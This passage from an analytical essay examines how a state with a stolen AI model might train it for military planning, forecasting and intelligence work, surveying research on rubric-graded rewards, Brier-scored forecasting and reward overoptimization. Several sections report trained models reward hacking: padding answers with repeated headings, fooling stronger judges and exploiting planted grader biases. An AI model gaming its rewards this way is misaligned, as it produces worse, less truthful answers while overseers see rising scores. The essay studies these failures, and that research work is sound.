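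Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The core team also discloses that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But a rerun of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way. That agent did find a dataset with real changes in it, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for testing its best idea.

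The larger difficulty in using the experiment to study transfer is that it does not compare models before and after training. It measures finished products whose developers trained them on many things at once. One would expect a wide gap between engineering and judgement if gains on checkable work carried over poorly, but also if judgement were improving at a healthy rate from a lower start.

### Do the other skills catch up?

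Anthropic leans towards the second reading. Its essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that every capability the company can measure has followed the same curve so far, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The essay also describes a test of research judgement built from 129 moments when a company researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 proposed a better next step than the researcher 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

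These figures support broad transfer less strongly than they appear to. A Claude model did the judging in both cases. The researcher's wrong turns were also easy to beat, as Anthropic acknowledges. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The "open-ended" category also includes much that a grader could check. In the essay's example, an engineer asked Claude to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting. Nobody knew the answer beforehand, but they could check it by seeing whether the crashes stopped, whereas a judgment about a foreign leader's intentions is harder to check.

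There is less disagreement about what remains difficult than the headline claims suggest. Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end, and the two rejected papers went wrong in much the same areas. It thinks models may eventually acquire this kind of judgement, as they have other skills they once lacked. It also allows that more computation and data might never produce the judgement of a great researcher, though it considers a stall unlikely.

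Even if every skill improved together, that wouldn't show that gains in one caused gains in the others. A large company can build a separate grader and practice environment for each skill it cares about, and the market suggests that companies do. The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a supplier to several leading developers, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Much of that work consists of building specialised environments, such as imitation banking websites. Chetan Rane, who runs that product line, told him that some generalisation is proven but that "there are fundamental limitations". Rane has an interest in saying so because he sells the environments, but his customers would hardly need so many if practice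 in mathematics and code were enough. A state that stole one model and had graders only for mathematics would lack most of these graders and environments.

It is also unclear how long the curve can continue. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from longer reasoning per answer. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more computation per answer takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Such increases were practical at first because developers started from very little, but he expects further ones to become impractical soon. This is compatible with Anthropic's steady curve, which would look steady until the increases ended. Ord's estimate doesn't measure transfer, but if he is right, a developer can't count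 on ever more mathematics training to make up for a low rate of transfer.

If his ratio also holds for smaller steps, a tenfold cut in reinforcement learning lowers performance about as much as a threefold cut in computation per answer, because the square root of 10 is a little over 3. A state could then offset much of the effect of a tighter compute cap by letting its model reason about three times as long, which the cap wouldn't count. This would help most with skills the model already has. When Kirgis and colleagues moved from pilot runs without extended reasoning to full runs with it, the literature reviews and the writing improved, but the agents still abandoned good ideas too early and clung to weak ones.

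## Medical answers graded by written criteria

A state could score open-ended work such as planning directly, by having a model grade each attempt against a rubric, instead of hoping that practice in mathematics will carry over. Researchers have documented this approach best in medicine, where many questions have no single correct answer but doctors can often say what a good answer would include.

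The standard version comes from Scale AI, a training-data supplier. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues turned lists of criteria into a reward for reinforcement learning. Much of the evidence of how the method fails also comes from Scale.

### From a reference answer to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues began with about 20,000 medical questions from existing datasets, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o used each question and its reference answer to write a rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria. No doctor wrote criteria at this stage, because the reference answers stood in for expert knowledge. GPT-4o also labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

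A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers during training. In the "explicit" version of the method, it decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. In the "implicit" version, the judge read the whole rubric with its labels and rated the answer from 1 to 10, and the trainer rescaled that rating to between 0 and 1.

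As an example of the explicit version, suppose a hiker asks what to do about a blister on the heel, and the model writes four answers.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises covering it with a clean dressing (Essential) | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Names signs of infection (Important) | 0.7 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Suggests how to prevent another (Optional) | 0.3 | yes | no | yes | no |
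| Avoids advising the hiker to peel off the skin (Pitfall) | 0.9 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Reward | 2.9 in all | 0.76 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Attempt A, for example, scores (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9)/2.9 = 0.76. The mean of the four rewards is 0.66, so GRPO makes C much more likely, A slightly more likely, and B and D less likely. Even without C, partial credit would give the other three different scores. But D gets almost a third of the reward just for avoiding one piece of bad advice.

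### What the rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, using 16 attempts per question on a single machine with eight processors. They compared rubrics with a baseline in which the same judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 overall, without a rubric or a reference answer. The model trained with the implicit version of the rubric reward scored up to 31% higher than the baseline on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. After training on a separate set of science questions, it scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond. Both percentages are relative to the baseline's score.

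A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had already written criteria, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
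| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added about 8 points, and so did giving it a rubric written without one. Combining the two added 12. Rubrics that a model wrote from good reference answers did about as well as those written by physicians, since the one-point difference is probably noise. This suggests that experts' time may be better spent on the answers than on the criteria. In another comparison, rubrics written by the same model from reference answers scored 37.2%.

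That comparison also showed that the weights mattered little. Removing the importance labels gave a score of 38.8%, and dropping the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, though keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. *GAPS* (2025), another medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench for having people set its weights without stating a rationale. For training, at least, a state probably wouldn't need to spend long debating the weights.

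There are reasons to discount the headline gains. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to exploit its grading mistakes would have scored well on both. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have known answers. But for a model that starts with a third of those questions right, a 7% relative improvement is only about two percentage points, less than the difference Yin and colleagues saw between two random seeds.

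### What HealthBench cost in physicians' time

HealthBench is the largest published example of the expert work this kind of grading requires. OpenAI produced its 5,000 conversations partly by generating them with models and partly by having people probe models for weaknesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which GPT-4.1 uses to grade answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

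*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics for notes of clinic visits. Each rubric took an average of 17.7 minutes, or $29.50 at $100 an hour, while a model wrote rubrics for about two cents each. At the clinicians' pace, HealthBench's 5,000 rubrics would have taken about 1,475 hours, less than one person's working year. They may well have taken longer, since they cover a much wider range of medicine.

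Checking the grader took a second round of work, in which 186 of the physicians judged whether answers met the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two graders who passed cases at random at the overall rate of 77% would disagree on about 35%, so the physicians agreed only moderately better than chance. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

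Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, so replacing unusually strict or lenient doctors wouldn't have helped much. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This suggests that experts should describe each case fully before they refine the criteria, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular case and couldn't be predicted from the rubric's wording or the medical specialty.

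### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Before anyone was training language models on rubrics, OpenAI researchers measured how reward hacking develops. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested how real quality changes as a model learns to satisfy an imperfect reward model. Collecting human judgments throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those to train a language model, and tracked the scores that the large and small reward models gave the language model's output.

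Both scores rose at first, but later the "gold" score, from the model standing in for people, began to fall while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed the formula R = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. Roughly, α measures the early gain from training, and β measures how fast the reward model's flaws reduce that gain. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Because α/β is in the exponent, a small improvement in the reward model can allow much more useful training. If α/β is 3, for example, cutting β by a fifth roughly doubles the value of d at the peak.

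Reward models did better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they barely beat guessing. Penalising drift from the starting model, a common precaution, only had an effect similar to stopping training early and did not raise the best gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Explicit rubrics can still be exploited. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw the same rise and fall when they trained an 8-billion-weight model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench whose rubrics were not used in training. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The score from the training judge climbed to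 72%, and the gap between the two grew from 29 points to 44. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

The late answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which could satisfy criteria about organisation on almost any question. On science questions, every late answer reached the length limit. The stronger judge can make mistakes, but a constant bias could not explain why its score fell while the other judge's rose.

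### Mistakes by the judge and gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two causes of this failure. To find the judge's mistakes, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

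Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. In the blister example, a judge might credit attempt A with naming signs of infection if it told the hiker to "keep an eye on it".

The second cause remains even if the judge makes no mistakes. An answer could meet all four blister criteria, also claim that blisters heal overnight, and still get full marks. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent.

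The same panel compared medical answers from before and after the model was trained with the stronger judge. It preferred the later answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the earlier ones on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

These judgments still come from models, and a panel of doctors might object less to long answers. But the fall in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste. It also makes the 31% gain on HealthBench less convincing, because about three-quarters of the rubric weight there rewards including information too. A model could score higher by writing longer answers, even if they contained more mistakes.

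### A cheap partial remedy

In September 2026 Scale Labs, the company's research site, presented rubric dropout as a one-line fix. At each training step, the trainer leaves out a random share of the criteria. It leaves out the same ones for every attempt at a given question, so the scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing on the steps that omit that criterion. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-weight model in Yang and colleagues' experiments. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

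| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The largest late gains were 3 points in medicine, with a 4-billion-weight model, and 7 in science. Dropping similarly worded criteria as a group added another 1 to 3 points, because dropping only one often leaves a near-duplicate that still rewards the same trick. Almost every result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

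Dropout slowed the decline but raised the medical peak by no more than a fraction of a point. Stopping the ordinary medical run at step 240 would have produced a better model than the average late checkpoint with dropout. But knowing when to stop requires a trustworthy second judge, and the stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per word as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. When that drop stops shrinking, the model has stopped learning the criteria. In their four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

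*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to rewards that can't distinguish excellent answers from great ones. If this is right, better criteria for the best answers would help more than additional criteria for mediocre ones. A state would then need experts who could explain why one very good plan was better than another.

A stronger judge doesn't always help either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by automatic graders, describes an experiment in which judges that reasoned before scoring did not prevent reward hacking. The trained model learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge, and it won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and models exploited six of them, the first after 68 training steps.

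### Using the reference answer without a rubric

If good reference answers provide much of the benefit, a trainer might skip the rubric. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), Su and colleagues have a second model compare each attempt with a free-form reference answer. The reward is the model's confidence that the two match, so 80% confidence gives a reward of 0.8. This works when an expert can write the correct answer in a sentence or two but no program can recognise the same answer in different words. The second model can still make mistakes, as a rubric judge can.

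VeriFree, which Zhou and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, computes rewards using only the model being trained. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward rises with the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. This suits short answers, because the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a five-word answer has a probability of 0.59, but a 200-word answer has a probability of less than one in a billion.

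JEPO, from NeurIPS 2025, uses the logarithm of that probability, which stays manageable for long answers. The logarithm for the 200-word example is about −21. This allows training on material such as written proofs.

These last two methods avoid a judge's mistakes by doing without a judge, but they reward the model for making one particular text more likely. This is close to rewarding the truth when the text states a medical fact. If a military problem has several good plans, though, the others would go unrewarded, much as a software test that accepts only one correct solution rejects the rest. With a rubric, any plan that meets the criteria can get full marks, unless the criteria simply require the details of one favourite plan.

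### What a ministry would need

A defence ministry could supply the experts' time, since 20,000 rubrics at 17.7 minutes each would take about 5,900 hours, or three to four years of work for one person. It would also need to organise the work. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) divided its work among 14 clinicians, of whom two set the scope, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence behind them and two settled disputes. Each criterion had to describe a single behaviour, which makes it harder for a judge to credit an answer that meets only half of it. An intelligence service could use its existing written standards for analysis as a starting point for its criteria.

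Good reference answers would be harder to get for military plans than for medical questions. Gunjal and colleagues found theirs in public datasets, and medical writers can draw on trials and treatment guidelines. A defence ministry has archives of plans, but it never carried out most of them, and some that succeeded may have done so because the enemy blundered. Officers would have to write or vet many of the references themselves, and a sound plan takes far longer to write than an answer to a simple medical question. A model could then turn each reference into criteria for a few cents.

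The ministry would also have to decide how far good points may offset bad ones. In the blister example, telling the hiker to peel off the skin lowers the reward by less than a third, and a plan with one fatal flaw could score well under the same formula. *ClinConsensus* instead requires an answer to meet enough criteria together to reach a threshold. The ministry could go further and give no reward to any plan that failed an essential criterion, but it would lose some of the partial credit that makes rubrics useful for training.

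A capable judge might cost very little. GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, agreed with the panel of Mahmoud and colleagues on 92% of medical and science criteria. A ministry could run it on its own machines without sending secret plans to a foreign company. It could also use the stolen model as a judge, but that model might miss the same errors as the trainee. Neither model has been shown to be able to grade campaign plans. To test them, the ministry would need to have officers independently judge a large sample of plans, as the physicians did for HealthBench, and compare each model's verdicts with theirs. If the officers disagreed with one another as often as the physicians did, the test could rule out a bad judge but would be little help in choosing between two fairly good ones.

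## Forecasting world events: letting the outcome give the score

A model trained on a rubric learns to satisfy the experts behind it, or the judge that stands in for them, but a forecast can be scored against what actually happens. If a model gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting until July, a one-line program can compute the score once the outcome is known. The difficulty is the delay, because training needs thousands of scores and waiting months for each one is impractical.

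Researchers avoid most of the delay by using events that have already happened. A language model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff, and the model has no information about later events. A trainer can ask about events after the cutoff, supply only news published before they happened, and score the answers immediately. The task is also replayable, because a model can forecast the same election a thousand times from the same news.

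### A score that rewards honest probabilities

The usual reward is the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The reward is therefore −(p − y)², which is higher when the forecast is closer to the outcome. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 earns −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. Reporting 0.9 earns −0.01 or −0.81, for an average of −0.25. Reporting 0.5 also averages −0.25, so in this example too much caution and too much confidence lower the average reward equally.

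If the true chance is q, the average reward is −q(1 − q) − (p − q)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if, as here, reporting one's real belief is the only way to get the best average score. Some natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. If the reward were minus the distance between p and y, and the true chance were 0.7, reporting 0.7 would earn −0.42 on average and reporting 1.0 would earn −0.30, so training would push the model towards false certainty.

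Brier scores for yes/no questions usually run from 0 to 1, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. For questions with several possible outcomes, researchers add up the squared errors for every outcome, so the scale runs from 0 to 2.

### One outcome is a noisy grade

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only on average. Whenever the event in the example happens, an overconfident forecast of 100% scores better than an honest forecast of 70%, and training reinforces the overconfidence.

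*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, tested how much random outcomes hinder training, using school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model earned more reward the closer it came to the correct answer. For a second copy, Levy treated each correct answer as a percentage chance, drew a random yes or no with that chance, and based the reward on the draw. After 512 examples, the first copy was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third copy, rewarded only for putting its answers in the correct format, reached about 67.5%, so the second copy learned nothing useful from the random outcomes at this scale.

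The same thing happened with real events, where models that Levy trained on the outcomes of past questions ended up answering 50% to everything. Training went better when Levy replaced the outcomes with current prices from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. A price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance, which is a much less noisy target than a yes or a no and is available before the event. After training on 512 markets, models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, did. But a model trained this way learns to imitate the market, and many of a state's questions would have no public market. The state could ask a panel of its own analysts for probabilities instead, though this would take up their time.

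In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues had already got better results from outcomes alone by using far more questions. They gave a 14-billion-weight model 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket with news headlines from before the forecast date, and later added about 100,000 machine-written questions. They trained it on each question only once, in date order, because by a second pass it could have memorised the outcome. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven of its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, which was probably at least ten times as large.

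### How a common normalisation step teaches overconfidence

Turtel and colleagues had trouble with the original form of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With it, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. The share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9% when they left out the division.

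Suppose, for example, that an event has a true chance of 80%, and half of the model's attempts say 80% while the other half say 95%. If the event happens, the 95% forecasts score 0.019 above the group's average. If it doesn't, they score 0.131 below it. Weighting each case by its probability puts them 0.011 below the group's average overall, so training correctly favours the 80% forecasts. But the standard deviation of the group's scores is also 0.019 in the first case and 0.131 in the second. Dividing by it turns the small gain into +1 and the large loss into −1. The gain comes four times as often as the loss, so training now favours the 95% forecasts.

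Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove a general version of this for questions with any number of outcomes. With large groups, the division has the same effect as dividing the true chance of each outcome by the standard deviation of the scores the attempts would get if that outcome occurred, and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the example, the update would push the forecast toward about 97% instead of 80%. With other patterns of scores, the distortion can flatten the probabilities instead of producing overconfidence.

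In their experiments, the division did produce overconfidence. After 39 training steps, the Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Part of this gap arose because the run with the division gave 121 unusable answers, while the other gave 3. Among forecasts that were usable in both runs, the probabilities were still significantly worse with the division, but the model's favourite outcome was correct about as often, with no significant difference. A trainer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. This result is also a reason to discount Levy's failure with outcomes, because those runs kept the division, a choice Levy regrets in a later note to the thesis.

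### Turning the news into questions

Forecasting questions written by people are scarce, and *Curating the Future*, a later version of the OpenForecaster paper, adds that they lean towards topics popular in prediction markets. In the original version, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models write the questions from news reports. One example asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

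They preferred such questions to yes/no ones because bad reasoning still has about a 50% chance of getting a yes/no question right, and training then reinforces that reasoning. It will seldom produce the right name in answer to an open question. In a test with 20,000 questions of each kind, training on open questions raised accuracy on a separate set of open questions from 19.3% to 22.4%, while training on yes/no questions hardly helped. But training only on open questions did not improve yes/no forecasts, so the final mixture included 2,000 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

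The team started with 248,321 articles from five news outlets and had one model write three questions about each. Most of the work was discarding bad questions.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written by the first model | 744,963 |
| Judged valid by a second model | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Leaked answers removed | 150,500 |
| Unsuitable answers, such as numbers, removed | 62,279 |
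| Settled after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Answer leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date gets into the question or the evidence. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, despite instructions not to include it. The second model rewrote the passages that revealed it, which fixed about 90% of these cases, and the team found the rest with a text search. Search engines can also leak answers because publishers update old articles. The team therefore used fixed monthly copies of the news and supplied only passages published at least a month before the question's answer date.

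These precautions had a large effect. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question. After the team removed the leaks, training on the same number of questions made it better. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter worked better still.

Leakage can also come from the choice of questions. Suppose a trainer collects settled questions in June, including some about whether an event will happen by December. The December questions have settled early only if the event has already happened, so the model could learn to answer yes whenever the deadline is far off. Turtel and colleagues guarded against this by testing only on questions due to close before they collected the data.

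### OpenForecaster's results

The open questions needed a different form of the Brier score. The model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right, and scores 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. Scores range from −1 to 1, and higher is better. If the model's best guess has a chance c of being right, its average score is highest when it reports q = c, and that average is c². A guess with a 5% chance therefore averages only 0.0025, so the model has almost no reason to look for a plausible answer to a hard question. When Chandak and colleagues trained on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. They then added one point for a correct answer, which raised the average score for the 5% guess to 0.0525 without changing the best probability to report. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

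The resulting model, OpenForecaster, has 8 billion weights. On 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size. It was more accurate than a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights but less accurate than several other large models. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 but much worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

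Some of the improvement carried over to tests of science and general facts, where OpenForecaster became better calibrated, meaning its stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right. The evidence that its long-range forecasts became more logically consistent is weaker. The main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency, but a table in the appendix gives 15% and 4%. That table also shows that the model became worse at making its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

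Writing and filtering the training questions cost about $2,200, and the final run took about 1,000 hours of processor time, a hundredth of what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

### Training the search for evidence

OpenForecaster learned from passages retrieved for it. Poor evidence can ruin a forecast, even when the model reasons well. In one of Levy's examples, a summary wrongly suggested that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down in time to settle a bet. The trained model gave this a 100% chance, while the market gave it 0.6%.

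AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues' system, also learns to find the evidence. It searches a news archive, reads articles and runs calculations before giving a probability for each possible outcome. The archive returns only articles published by the forecast date. Ye and colleagues began with GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with 106 billion weights, released in July 2025, and trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events with forecast dates between August 2025 and February 2026. They had the model forecast most events on several dates, which produced 3,965 tasks. They can score all the forecasts of an event against its one outcome, even though the right probability changes as news arrives.

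The model was tested on 230 events from March to May 2026 in Forecast-Dojo, a collection of forecasting tasks with dated evidence. The events had an average of almost eight possible outcomes each.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score (0 to 2) | Shortfall against the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 22.9% | 0.771 | 0.727 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 0.726 |
| The same, trained with OpenForecaster's method | 42.8% | 0.765 | 0.845 |
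| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 0.507 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 0.399 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 0.624 | 0.364 |

Before training, the model picked the right outcome nearly twice as often as uniform guessing, but its Brier score was only slightly better. It had useful information but assigned poor probabilities to the outcomes. The comparison with OpenForecaster's method is not entirely fair. That method gives a probability for only one answer, and Ye and colleagues spread the remainder evenly over the other outcomes, which probably made its score worse.

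Using several dates helped most with early forecasts. It improved the Brier score over the single-date version by 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks away and by 0.017 in the last three days. The extra dates added no new outcomes, though, so the 3,965 tasks still depend on 1,028 outcomes. Ye and colleagues also tried giving the model a notebook to carry from one date to the next, but the results were slightly worse. They suspect this is because each forecast was rewarded separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that helped a later forecast.

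### Missing evidence and misjudged evidence

Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's avoidable error into an information gap, which is the error from not finding relevant evidence in the archive, and a reporting gap, which is the error from giving a probability that the evidence it did find doesn't support.

For example, suppose two kinds of crisis are equally common and look the same until the forecaster reads one particular article. With that article, the right probability of war is 80% for one kind and 40% for the other. A forecaster who misses it should say 60%, but this one says 90%. On the yes/no scale, missing the article adds an average of 0.2² = 0.04 to the Brier score, and misjudging the other evidence adds 0.3² = 0.09. The total is 0.13, which equals the average of the squared gaps between 90% and the two right probabilities, 0.1² and 0.5². The two parts add up exactly because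 the Brier score is strictly proper, though only on average over many questions.

To see which part had improved, the team saved the articles the model found before and after training, then gave each set to several models that could not search for more.

| Model reading the articles | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
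| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every reader did better with the articles the model found after training, so the model had learned to search in a way that helped others too. But better searching accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement from 0.702 to 0.628. The rest came from better use of the same articles, and AlphaBet was also 0.036 better with no articles. Much of what it learned may therefore be how to give more sensible probabilities in general. That would still be useful to an intelligence service, but it would be a smaller gain than a better understanding of foreign governments.

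GPT-5.6 Terra, which had none of this training, read both sets of articles better than AlphaBet did. Ye and colleagues didn't test this, but a state that stole a model this strong might gain less from the training than they did, because the model would have fewer bad habits to correct.

### Comparison with human forecasters

Polymarket's prices combine the views of many people with money at stake, which makes them a demanding human standard. In the test by Turtel and colleagues, the market's Brier score was 0.151, much better than the trained model's 0.190. The model still made a profit of $52 on $433 of simulated bets, almost all of it on questions where the market price was close to 50%. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still have some information that the price lacks. But even the untrained model made a profit, which suggests that some of the prices were out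 of date or that real traders could not have traded at them.

AlphaBet is more recent and also trails the crowd. The last column of the results table compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the crowd and the model gave to the actual outcome. AlphaBet's shortfall of 0.399 means that the crowd typically gave that outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as AlphaBet did, down from about 2.1 times before training. Traders could also use sources outside the archive, which held only English-language news. This result is for a mid-sized model from 2025, so stronger systems with better sources may do better against the crowd.

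### Which forecasts a state could train on

The older a model is, the more safe questions there are to train it on. Ye and colleagues could train on seven months of events because GLM-4.5-Air had been out for that long. A state that stole a model soon after its release would have few events from after its training cutoff, and would have to wait for new ones or train on probabilities from a market or a panel. Half of AlphaBet's training tasks were within eight days of the event's close, so short-range questions would build up quickly, but a question about whether a rival will finish a ten-year shipbuilding programme would take far longer to settle. An intelligence service might also have records of older events that never became public, so the model could not have read about them.

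Rare crises are a harder problem, because errors in small probabilities barely change the Brier score. If the true chance of a war is 3% and a model predicts 1%, the error adds an average of 0.02² = 0.0004 per question to its score. Luck in individual outcomes moves the score far more, so it would take nearly 1,200 independent questions for the average difference from a correct 3% forecast to reach twice its standard error. That is more than the number of events in AlphaBet's whole training set, and there haven't been 1,200 independent chances of a war between major powers. A model could learn from more common events and apply the same habits to rare ones, but there would be too few outcomes to check whether it had done so correctly.

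A government also can't learn from a forecast what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose governments usually reinforce a border when they expect an attack. Attacks will then follow reinforcements fairly often, and a model trained on outcomes will rightly raise its estimate when it reads that troops are arriving. That doesn't mean sending troops makes an attack more likely, since they may well deter one. A trainer can ask for two forecasts, one if the government sends troops and one if it doesn't, but only one of those things will happen, so the other forecast will never get a score.

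## Intelligence assessments: grading the reasoning when the outcome is hidden

Forecasts are only part of what intelligence analysts write. Suppose a country sends three brigades towards a neighbour's border. An assessment might state that the brigades have moved, that they moved because of a dispute over fishing rights, that the country's leader wants to frighten the neighbour, and that an attack within six months is unlikely. Different people would have to check these claims, and some would take much longer to check than others.

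| Part of the assessment | Who could check it | How late |
|---|---|---|
| What happened: the brigades moved | Anyone with satellite images or a source on the spot | Often days, sometimes years |
| Why: the fishing dispute | Officials of that country, or historians with its records | Usually decades, if ever |
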